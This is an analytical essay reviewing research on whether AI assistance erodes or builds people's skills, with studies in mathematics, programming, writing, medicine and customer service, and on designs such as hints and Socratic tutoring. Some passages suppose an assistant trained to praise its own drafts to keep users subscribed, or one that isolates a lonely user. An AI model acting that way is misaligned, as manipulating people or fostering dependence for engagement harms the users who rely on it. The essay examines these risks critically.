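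Some loss of skill is acceptable if the person can recover in time. A programmer who needs two weeks to become fluent again in an old language can usually take two weeks, but a pilot taking over from a failed autopilot may have less than a minute. Even after a quick recovery, a person's judgement may remain changed in ways that tests of speed and accuracy miss. A recruiter who stops using an AI to rank applicants might return to their old reading pace within days but still prefer the candidates the AI would have chosen. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite some evidence of this carry-over from an experiment by Vicente and others, in which medical students kept making an AI's characteristic mistake after they stopped using it.

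In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". A programmer, for example, may want a finished function without a lesson in how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. The constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. The company uses it in training, though Claude might not always live up to it (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

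This criterion allows people to want different things, but it is unreliable when the AI has influenced what they want. Suppose Nadia writes her own letters until an assistant starts telling her that its versions sound more professional. Three years later she says, after some thought, that she would rather not write anything herself. She means it, but she might have answered differently if the assistant had never commented on her writing. She may also have asked the assistant to help her think it through.

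One test is whether Nadia would still endorse the arrangement if she knew how her preference had come about. This is better than asking what she would have said three years ago, because people often come to value things through experience, and her earlier self did not know how much time she would save. Askell and Carlsmith suggest a similar test for recognising manipulation, that it is a warning sign if Claude expects people to be upset on learning how it tried to influence them. Nadia might not mind if the assistant's letters were better and it said so honestly, but she probably would if its developer had trained it to praise its own drafts because this kept people subscribed.

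Researchers could also compare Nadia with similar people whose assistants never commented on their writing. If most of them still want to write their own letters, her assistant's comments probably changed her mind. That would be a reason to give her endorsement less weight, though it would not prove that her new preference is mistaken.

Claude has to guess what a person would endorse, and Anthropic earns money when people use Claude. Both are reasons to worry that Claude will judge too much reliance acceptable. Askell and Carlsmith try to counter this by stating that Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance that is not in a person's genuine interest, and that it should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. They also ask Claude to foster independent thinking over reliance on itself. Whether Claude's behaviour meets these standards has to be tested empirically, as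 does the effect of other developers' policies.

Besides endorsement, Askell and Carlsmith consider trust. They think people can healthily depend on an AI for information, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that their trust responds to how reliable the source is. People therefore need a way to find out when the AI is wrong and act on it. This ability to contest an AI includes questioning its output, checking it against another source and overriding it. Formal permission to do these things is not enough. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues observe that people can remain "in the loop" while their practical capacity to intervene changes.

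Yet someone who can contest every answer an AI gives may still depend on it. A tax adviser might find any error in a return an AI has prepared but no longer be able to prepare one without it. If the developer triples the price, the adviser has little choice but to pay. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. If so, withdrawing or altering an AI that people have come to think with may be more serious than changing an ordinary product.

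### A programmer, a trainee doctor and a lonely user

Each criterion matters more for some people than for others, and so does the choice of comparison. The table applies to a programmer who never wants to learn a particular language, a trainee doctor, and someone who uses an AI for emotional support.

| | Useful comparison | When to test | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Similar programmers who learned the language | When the code next fails | Nobody on the team can find out why it failed |
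| Trainee doctor | Trainees who had to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's | At the end of training and some years later | The doctor misses the AI's errors or cannot handle urgent cases without it |
| Person seeking emotional support | Similar people who joined a support group | After several months | The person has fewer people to turn to, or is less willing to do so |

The programmer is the easiest case. Suppose they work mainly in Python and need one small component in Rust, a language they have no interest in. The coding agent writes better Rust than they do, their role does not require any, and they endorse the arrangement. They have not lost a skill, because they never had it. They are less able to contest the agent's work because they cannot read the code, but they can still test it or ask a colleague who knows Rust to check it. That is probably enough for a component that resizes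 images, but one that processes payments needs someone on the team who can read the code. The judgement would also change if the programmer became responsible for more of the Rust code or decided to learn the language.

The trainee doctor may start with just as little skill, but this role requires it. Recovery time is a poor criterion here because nobody can recover an ability they never acquired. Selective use is also difficult because trainees often cannot tell when the AI's diagnosis is worse than their own. In an experiment by Vicente and others, students who had trained with a flawed AI later made errors in 26 percent of the cases it had tended to get wrong, compared with 1 percent for those who had trained without it. They did slightly better on other cases. The task was artificial and the AI's error deliberate, but the results show why a single average score would be a poor way to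 assess trainees.

A doctor's endorsement of their own reliance is an especially weak test here because much of the harm falls on patients. A trainee at the end of a long shift may sincerely prefer to follow the AI, and might still prefer it after careful reflection, but the patients who need a doctor to notice the AI's mistake have not agreed to this. Their interests do not require every doctor to practise as if AI did not exist. If hospitals will nearly always have it, trainees need to be good at catching its errors as well as at diagnosing alone, and a test could measure both by planting mistakes in the AI's advice. It is less clear how well a doctor can learn to catch errors without first learning to make the diagnosis.

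Unaided performance is harder to define for the person who seeks emotional support. The relevant abilities include calming down after a bad day, making friends, and asking them for help. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude can provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. An AI that did this might help someone through a difficult month and encourage them to call their sister. An AI that was always available and never encouraged contact with anyone else might make the month just as bearable but leave the person more isolated.

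Comparing users with non-users would not show which of these had happened, because people who already lack support are more likely to seek it from an AI. Users have to be compared with people who were equally lonely at the start. Several criteria are also hard to apply. Friendships that have lapsed for two years may not recover in two weeks. The person's endorsement is sincere, but they may be judging the AI against a life that has become emptier since they began using it. They may seem free to contest the AI because they argue with it every evening, yet have no say when the developer replaces the model and its manner changes. The number of people they could call that night would be better evidence of dependence than how often they disagree with the AI.

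## What does repeated AI use do to people's own skill?

People who practise with AI sometimes do worse on their own afterwards and sometimes better. Most of the experiments cover a single session and test people minutes later, or at most about a week later, so they are better evidence of how AI affects learning something new than of what years of use do to an established skill. Two workplace studies cover months of use, but researchers didn't assign the AI at random in either one.

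### Higher practice scores without higher test scores

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some classes practised as usual, some had an open chatbot that could supply answers, and some had a guided AI tutor that gave hints prepared by teachers. Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the chatbot and 127 percent higher with the tutor, as Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised as usual, while the tutor group showed no detectable difference.

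The 17 percent is a relative figure. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot group lost about 5 points on the exam, after gaining 14 in practice. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data in October 2026 and found that the practice gains hold up, but that the exam loss could be due to chance. The exam result is uncertain because the researchers assigned whole classrooms to the three kinds of practice. Students in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so 44 classrooms provide much less independent evidence than 1,000 students assigned one by one. Also, 6 of the 13 chatbot classrooms had teachers with no class in either of the other groups, which makes the chatbot's effect hard to separate from the teacher's.

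A reanalysis using methods suited to a small number of classrooms gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the chatbot's effect on the exam that runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5. The estimated loss shrinks from 5 points to 2 if the analysis ignores differences between teachers. The best estimate is still a loss, so the reanalysis does not show that the chatbot was harmless.

The result for the guided tutor is more certain. It raised practice scores by 36 points, but its effect on exam scores was probably between a 4-point loss and a 3-point gain. The exam came minutes after practice and used matching problems, so students could easily apply what they had just learned, but nobody tested what they remembered a week later.

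Programmers learning a new tool showed a clearer loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant on two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes, and the assistant could write the complete solution if asked. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, while the other group averaged 67 percent. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

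The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that people need when they check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The study had only 52 participants, so the true gap in quiz scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The researchers also paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study the code.

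The programmers who used AI learned less about Trio than those who did not. None of them knew Trio beforehand, so they had no existing skill in it to lose. AI use might affect programmers already fluent in Trio differently.

### Lost ability or lost patience?

People can also score lower because they give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured ability and persistence in three experiments for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online and analysed data from 1,058. In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the AI every solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and receive it. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

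Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and they knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Percent of the final three problems | Solved after AI help | Solved by comparison group | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
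| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could meet this threshold by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided pretest and gave the comparison group a sidebar of familiar worked solutions that disappeared when the AI did. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6. A 6-point gap amounts to about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people.

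The evidence that AI help reduced persistence is weaker than the evidence that it reduced performance. In the second fraction experiment, the largest of the three, the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips.

The participants used the AI for only about ten minutes and were tested immediately afterwards. Such a short experiment can show that AI help changes what people do next, but not that it causes lasting damage. The comparison group had just solved similar problems, so it may have been better prepared for the last three. Some people in the AI group may also have been annoyed at losing the AI. A third group that rested instead of practising would help to separate these explanations. If that group solved 71 percent of the fraction problems, as the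 AI group did, the AI would have done no more harm than a break.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which AI could reduce persistence over time. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. People who rarely struggle with a problem may also never find out what they can do. The researchers say they do not know whether the effects last for hours or build up with daily use.

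An experiment with logic puzzles gives some support to the idea that AI users miss out on practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people arrange six objects in order using five clues. During the middle phase, some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal one object's position. People who never asked for help improved greatly through practice alone, going from 2.0 correctly placed objects per minute in the first phase to 3.9 in the last.

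People with access to cheap AI help sped up by 1.3 objects per minute, compared with 1.95 for those without AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Their final accuracy was no lower than the other groups', but they took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI.

Wu and colleagues also found that participants who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. How often people asked made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for this effort and for initial ability. However, participants chose how long to try first, and people who persist with a puzzle may learn faster whether or not they have AI.

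### When people learn more with AI

Writing experiments have found the opposite effect. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson in five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". Participants then practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote their text according to those principles, practised alone, or did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

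The people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, so the average member of the AI group scored higher than about 65 percent of the other group. The advantage was just as large a day later, even though the AI group had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. When the researchers described the experiment to another 150 people, 65 percent expected practising alone to teach more.

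Two further experiments help explain this result. In one, people who revised a letter with the AI tool later wrote slightly better letters than people who got feedback from professional editors, and clearly better letters than people who searched Google for examples and tips. In the other, participants who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as those who used the tool, so most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example.

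The benefit was smaller when people judged the letters than when GPT-4o did. Lira and colleagues used GPT-4o to score how well each letter followed the five principles. The AI tool that people had practised with applied the same principles, so they could score well by imitating its style. Human judges, who compared letters in pairs, preferred letters by people who had practised with AI in 54 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent for letters by people who had practised alone. They saw no difference between letters from the AI group and letters from people who had worked with an editor.

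Students can also learn more about an unfamiliar subject with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the comparison group got 56 percent of the questions right, and the AI group scored almost 7 points higher. About a week later, the AI group was still 5 points ahead. It also wrote unaided essays that graders rated higher for style and relevance.

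The immediate test had only five questions, and all the students attended one college. Students with access to AI also broke the rules more often during that test, though Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. Only about two-thirds of the students allowed to use AI used it, so the group's average probably understates the effect on actual users.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments on AI and learning. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but the estimates ranged from losses to larger gains. The losses often came from experiments where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains often came from experiments where it acted as a coach.

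### Months of use at work

The best-known evidence of declining professional skill in these studies concerns colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies before they gained access to an AI system that marks possible adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, on live video. Lenharo reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations during the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it during the three months afterwards.

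That is six fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 100 examined, a fall of about a fifth. But the study compares different patients in two periods. If those examined without AI in the second period had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even with no loss of skill. The finding is a reason for concern, but it does not establish that the AI caused the decline.

A lower detection rate could also reflect reduced attention. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI may make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Doctors who have lost skill need practice, but if the problem is inattention, they may need a different routine on days without AI.

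Customer-service workers seem to have kept some of what they gained from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a company that gradually introduced an AI system that suggested replies during live chats. The 5,172 workers in the study resolved an average of 15 percent more problems per hour with the AI, according to Tsipursky. New workers who had the AI from the start resolved 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

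This faster progress could have come entirely from the AI's suggestions. To find out whether workers had learned anything, the researchers looked at technical failures that made the AI unavailable for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, workers still did better than they had before they received the AI. The improvement was larger for those who had used it longer and those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

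Unplanned outages show how people perform without AI during ordinary work, which this research rarely tests. But workers could probably still remember suggestions from earlier the same day, so brief outages do not show what they would retain after months without the AI. People who followed the suggestions closely may also have been faster learners to begin with. Managers decided who received the AI first, although Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond still found productivity gains when they used the dates that whole teams, rather than individual workers, started using it.

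Lenharo describes a 2018 study, co-written by information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila, of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system was an older kind of automation that did not use AI, but the case shows that even people who do a job every day can forget the parts a machine does for them.

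Some long experiments have no group without AI. Contractor and Reyes mention a 12-week chess training programme in which Poulidis and colleagues compared AI tips given at key moments with AI help on demand. That comparison cannot show whether people would have learned more without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but not on the scale at which people now use AI, while usage data cover that scale but can't measure whether people acquire the skill. The customer-service study partly overcomes this problem because the company's records included work done during outages. Other companies could compare workers' performance during outages in the same way if they account for differences in workload.

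### Why the results differ

The table puts five of the experiments on a common scale. Each figure is the difference, in standard deviations, between the scores of people who had used AI and those of the comparison group on a test taken without AI.

| | What the AI could supply | Difference on first unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Answers to mathematics problems | −0.19, possibly due to chance |
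| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Answers to fraction problems | −0.20 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code and explanations | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations, summaries and essay text | +0.27 |
| Lira and colleagues, first writing experiment | A rewritten version of a letter | +0.38 |

One possible explanation is that answers harm learning while explanations and examples help. The ways people used the AI within each experiment are consistent with this. In the second fraction experiment, the 61 percent of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as the comparison group. Among the programmers, the four who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent. Two others had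 the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked. They averaged 86 percent, but two people are too few to support a general conclusion.

But participants in the fraction experiment chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who had access to it but said they had not used it solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the comparison group. Since the two groups had almost the same experience, the people who didn't use the AI were probably better at the task or more interested in it from the beginning, in ways that the three-question pretest missed. The people who asked for answers may similarly have been weaker or less interested.

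The writing experiments provide stronger evidence about examples because the researchers randomly assigned who saw one. They show that a good example can teach people without practice. This may not work for every task, however. Readers can see the principles of good writing in a well-written letter, but the answer to the fraction problem above, 5/16, does not show how to reach it. Lira and colleagues doubt that their result extends to mathematics and programming.

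Starting skill does not consistently explain the results. In customer service, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36 percent more problems per hour with AI, while the most skilled became no faster and had slightly less satisfied customers. These figures measure work done with the AI, so they do not show who learned most. In the undergraduate experiment, students with better grades tended to gain more. Lira and colleagues found no difference by starting skill, and the programmers without AI did better at every level of experience. The doctors in Poland already had expert skills to lose, unlike new customer-service workers, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute their results to expertise.

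Feedback may matter too. Tsipursky suggests that customer-service workers learn by revising the AI's suggestion and seeing how the customer responds, while a student who copies a complete solution gets no such practice. In the fraction experiments, both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, but anyone who copied correct answers from the AI would rarely have seen it. None of these studies compared the same AI help with and without feedback, so they don't show whether feedback makes a difference.

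The same is true of people's motive to learn. The fractions and Trio experiments, the two that paid people regardless of how well they did, found losses. The writing and undergraduate experiments rewarded good performance on the unaided tests and found gains. The logic-puzzle experiment also paid for correct answers, but its participants showed no gain from AI. Lira and colleagues found that AI helped people about equally whether or not they were strongly motivated to improve their writing. Researchers would have to vary the reward within one experiment to find out how much it matters.

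Another possible reason is that people would have learned different amounts without AI. Practice alone nearly doubled people's speed at logic puzzles, so replacing some of that practice with AI help could reduce how much they learn. But in the first writing experiment, people who had practised alone did no better the next day than people who had not practised. Those who used AI therefore lost little by not practising alone, and they learned something from the example.

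The effect may also depend on which part of the work the AI takes over. The undergraduates with access to AI spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching for information, and the test covered facts and concepts they could learn by reading. The programmers with AI had fewer errors to fix, and they did worst on questions about finding errors. These results suggest that AI reduces learning when it replaces the activity that teaches the skill being tested. This explanation comes from comparing finished studies, so it needs a direct test. Researchers could let one group of programmers use AI only to write code and another only to fix errors. If the explanation is correct, the second group should later be worse at finding errors, even if the AI saves both groups the same amount of time.

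## Which AI behaviour leaves people more capable?

If AI reduces learning by doing the work that teaches a skill, developers may be able to prevent this by changing how it helps. The same model can give an answer, offer a hint, ask a question or stay silent. The table lists the main options, their intended effects, and how each can fail.

| Form of help | Intended effect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
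| Answer | The person compares it with their own attempt | The person copies it without making an attempt |
| Hint | It narrows the search but leaves the last steps to the person | It gives away too much or too little |
| Explanation | The person can check the reasoning and reuse it | It makes a wrong answer more convincing |
| Question | It breaks the problem into parts the person can solve | The person cannot answer it either |
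| Feedback | The person finds out which of their own answers were wrong | Nobody knows the right answer yet |
| Delay | The person thinks before seeing the AI's answer | The person just waits |
| Silence | The person practises alone or avoids bad advice | The person stays stuck |

Most products combine several of these behaviours. In the Turkish experiment, for instance, the guided mathematics tutor withheld answers and used hints that teachers had prepared, while the open chatbot did neither, so we cannot tell from the results which difference mattered.

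### Questions compared with explanations

To find out how much the form of help matters, researchers have to keep the task the same. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compared four forms of help for 400 adults who had failed to write an equation for the amount of fencing around a field. Everyone practised on the same three similar problems. After each attempt, some people saw only the correct equation. Others also read a general explanation. For a third group, a language model added an explanation of the person's own mistake. The rest chatted with a Socratic tutor, a language model that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions.

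In one problem, 500 feet of fencing enclosed a rectangular yard except for a 10-foot gate. A participant proposed x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate changed it, and then whether the gate took up a whole side or only 10 feet of one. The participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. People in this group corrected 131 of their 206 errors with the tutor's help.

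On a test straight afterwards, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points higher than the two explanation groups on harder versions of the practised problems. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. Given the data, the true advantage could be anything from almost zero to about 18 points, and it did not extend to the two questions that went beyond what people had practised. Personalised explanations were not measurably better than general ones, and neither kind was reliably better than just seeing the correct equation.

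The Socratic group practised for 13 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other groups. With six more minutes, the other groups could have tried two or three more problems, so the experiment doesn't show that questions are the best use of a fixed amount of time. The Socratic group seemed to like the questions, though, and rated the session more interesting and less frustrating than the explanation groups did.

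Who starts the conversation may also matter. The Socratic tutor stepped in after every attempt, whereas many AI tutors wait for students to ask. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial of one such tutor, Khan Academy's Khanmigo, in 18 middle schools. The median student used it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made errors. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per year, roughly the same gain as from Khan Academy's exercises without generative AI, compared with an average of 0.32 for human tutoring.

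An AI tutor that responds to each mistake can match a human tutor on a short task. No More Marking, an assessment company, describes a trial in five British secondary schools that used the learning platform Eedi for mathematics. Students who got a question wrong received a fixed hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with an AI tutor whose messages a person supervised. According to Eedi, over 90 percent of students in both chat groups then answered the same question correctly, compared with 65 percent of those who got the hint. On the next question, which tested a related idea, 66 percent answered correctly after chatting with the AI tutor, 60 percent after chatting with the human tutor, and 56 percent after the hint. Eedi describes this as a small first study. As in the fencing experiment, the benefit was much smaller on new material than on the problem the student had just discussed.

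### Feedback and corrective dialogue

When an AI only gives advice, people may never learn whether their own judgement was right. Federico Cabitza and Lucia Vicente (2026) had medical students practise diagnosis with AI advice, with advice plus a confidence score, or with feedback on the result of every case. The students then worked without AI on 70 cases, 30 of which depended on a hidden diagnostic criterion.

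Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data for the 221 students in these three groups. Students who had received feedback got 56 percent of the 30 hidden-criterion cases right, compared with 48 percent after advice and 46 percent after advice with confidence scores. Both differences are larger than chance would easily explain. Cabitza and Vicente assigned students by month of birth, so the comparison is fair only if birth month is unrelated to diagnostic ability, which seems likely.

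But the students may not have learned the hidden criterion. The correct answer in all 30 cases was "positive", so a student's score was the percentage of those cases they called positive. A student who learned nothing but began to answer "positive" 56 percent of the time instead of 48 percent would show the same improvement. The other 40 cases give some reason to suspect this, because the feedback group did slightly worse on them than the other two groups, at 74 percent against 78 and 80. Over all 70 cases, the three groups were almost equal. To separate learning from a general shift towards "positive", researchers would need similar-looking cases without the hidden sign, which a student who had learned the criterion would call negative.

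A conversation can also correct a specific false belief. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) reports the experiment on psychology misconceptions that helped illustrate why comparison groups matter. Each participant rated statements such as "We only use 10% of our brain's full potential" and explained why they believed the one they rated highest. In one group, an AI used this explanation to argue against the belief over three rounds of conversation. A second group had a neutral conversation, and a third read a textbook-style passage of similar length.

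The table shows average belief, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), among people who answered all four surveys.

| | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective AI dialogue | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Neutral AI dialogue | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The effect of the dialogue lasted at least two months, but on average people had moved from near certainty to doubt without rejecting the belief. The dialogue also didn't noticeably reduce other misconceptions, so people seem to have learned a fact without getting better at spotting myths.

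It is less clear that the conversation itself was responsible. Corbett and Tangen found no reliable difference between dialogue and textbook after two months. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, who included participants with incomplete data, estimated that the dialogue was still about 8 points ahead, but whether that lead is statistically significant depends on the method of analysis. They also note that the textbook passages never named the misconception. Part of the dialogue's advantage may therefore come from telling people directly that they were wrong, which a better text could also do.

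### When do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations are the most common way to help people judge an AI's advice, but the reliance experiments showed that they do not always work. Moghaddam and Alipour conclude from the research they reviewed that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make checking the advice easy compared with doing the task.

A simple calculation shows why the cost matters. If checking would reveal any error, it saves time on average when

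time to check < chance that the AI is wrong × time lost to an undetected error.

Suppose a coding agent gets 10 percent of its changes wrong, and each undetected error takes up an hour of the programmer's time. It is then worth spending up to 6 minutes checking each change. If reading the code takes 15 minutes, it is reasonable for the programmer to accept every change without checking. Describing the code as "robust and efficient" doesn't help, because confirming that still takes 15 minutes. Checking becomes worthwhile if the agent identifies the single line that could fail and provides a test the programmer can run in 2 minutes. As agents improve, checks have to be faster to be worthwhile. At an error rate of 1 percent, a check saves time on average only if it takes less than 36 seconds.

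People who cannot check an AI's explanation may be persuaded by it even when it is wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which laypeople and doctors made diagnoses with a language model. Explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. If these are percentage points from the same starting level, the gains outweigh the losses once the AI is right more than 62 percent of the time. Explanations from an accurate AI could therefore raise average accuracy while making its remaining errors more harmful. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice, perhaps because their experience lets them check it quickly.

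Medical training alone may not be enough to protect people from misleading AI explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

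Designers can also try to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, an approach known as cognitive forcing. The system might ask for the person's own decision first, impose a delay, or hide the advice until the person requests it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that hiding advice in this way reduces overreliance. That research also found that people liked the more effective designs less.

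That drop in satisfaction does not seem inevitable. The Socratic tutor demanded more work than an explanation but left people less frustrated. A delay only postpones the answer, whereas the tutor's questions usually led people to solve the problem. People may mind extra effort that helps them less when they can see what it achieved.

### Letting an algorithm choose the help

No single form of help suits every person and every decision, so Buçinca and colleagues trained an algorithm to choose among several. Participants decided which of two sets of exercises was better for a fictional person, such as Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wanted to become more flexible and lose weight. A simulated AI recommended the wrong set in roughly a quarter of cases.

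The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns which actions lead to the highest reward. Before each decision, the algorithm considered five facts, which together define the state:

- whether the person scored high or low on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking
- which of four concepts the case tested, such as exercise intensity or safety
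- whether the AI's recommendation was right
- how well the person had done so far on that concept
- how well they had done on a few questions at the start

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states. In each state, the algorithm could choose one of four actions: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both on request. The reward was

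r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, *d* is 1 if they answer a later test question on the same concept correctly without AI, and λ sets how much the later result counts.

The researchers first gave 142 people randomly varied help and recorded the results, which an algorithm then used to learn a policy. The algorithm kept a table with an estimated value for every combination of state and action. It went through the records repeatedly and moved each estimate towards the observed reward. With λ = 0, for example, a correct answer might raise an estimate from 0.60 to 0.64. When optimising for learning, the algorithm set λ to 1 and also counted the value of the states that followed. The finished policy chose the action with the highest estimate in each state.

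Two experiments, with 316 and 964 new participants, tested the policies. The policies optimised for accuracy consistently led to better decisions than showing a recommendation and explanation every time. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition reached 75 percent accuracy with this kind of policy, compared with 59 percent on their own and 71 percent for the AI alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition reached 77 percent, compared with 73 percent for the AI alone. Both groups showed complementarity, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either did alone.

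These gains depended on the researchers telling the algorithm when the AI was wrong, information a real system would not have. The accuracy policy often withheld help when the AI was wrong and usually showed its recommendation when it was right. Even so, the people who reached 75 percent could have done much better. Someone who always followed the AI when it was right, and kept up their usual 59 percent when it was wrong, would have scored about 88 percent. A deployed system would have to rely on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, so its advantage would probably be smaller.

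Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy, but no more than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the second, overall learning did not differ significantly among the six policies. One likely reason is the small amount of data. The 142 original participants made about 3,400 decisions during practice, or only about 13 for each of the 256 combinations of state and action. Someone's answer to the current question also reflects the help they just received fairly directly, while a later test answer depends on everything that happened in between as well.

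Overreliance and learning can occur together. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. The explanations contained true facts about exercise even when they supported the wrong choice, so people could think about an explanation, learn from it, and still be misled.

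An algorithm can also choose what a person practises. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) in which almost 800 Taiwanese high-school students took a five-month Python course. They all had the same AI tutor, which did not give away answers. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem based on their answers, their code edits and the quality of their conversations with the tutor.

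The students with a personalised sequence did better on the final exam, and beginners gained most. The personalised group also practised for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the others. The researchers think the right level of difficulty kept them engaged. If so, the method works by getting students to practise more, but other ways of getting them to practise twice as long might bring the same benefit. The students had volunteered for the course and many were highly motivated, so others might respond differently.

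### Approval now or ability later

Developers of general-purpose assistants face the same choice as Buçinca and colleagues about what to reward. Users give feedback quickly and in large amounts, but a change in their ability may take months to appear. Training that rewards only immediate approval can favour help that people like over help that benefits them. In the invented figures below, the user's rating replaces *p* in the formula, and later unaided performance replaces *d*.

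| | Rating now | Unaided score later | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Asks guiding questions | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.66 |

In this example, training would favour asking questions over giving answers only if λ were above about 0.57, so a developer who weighted both results equally (λ = 0.5) would still end up with an AI that gives answers.

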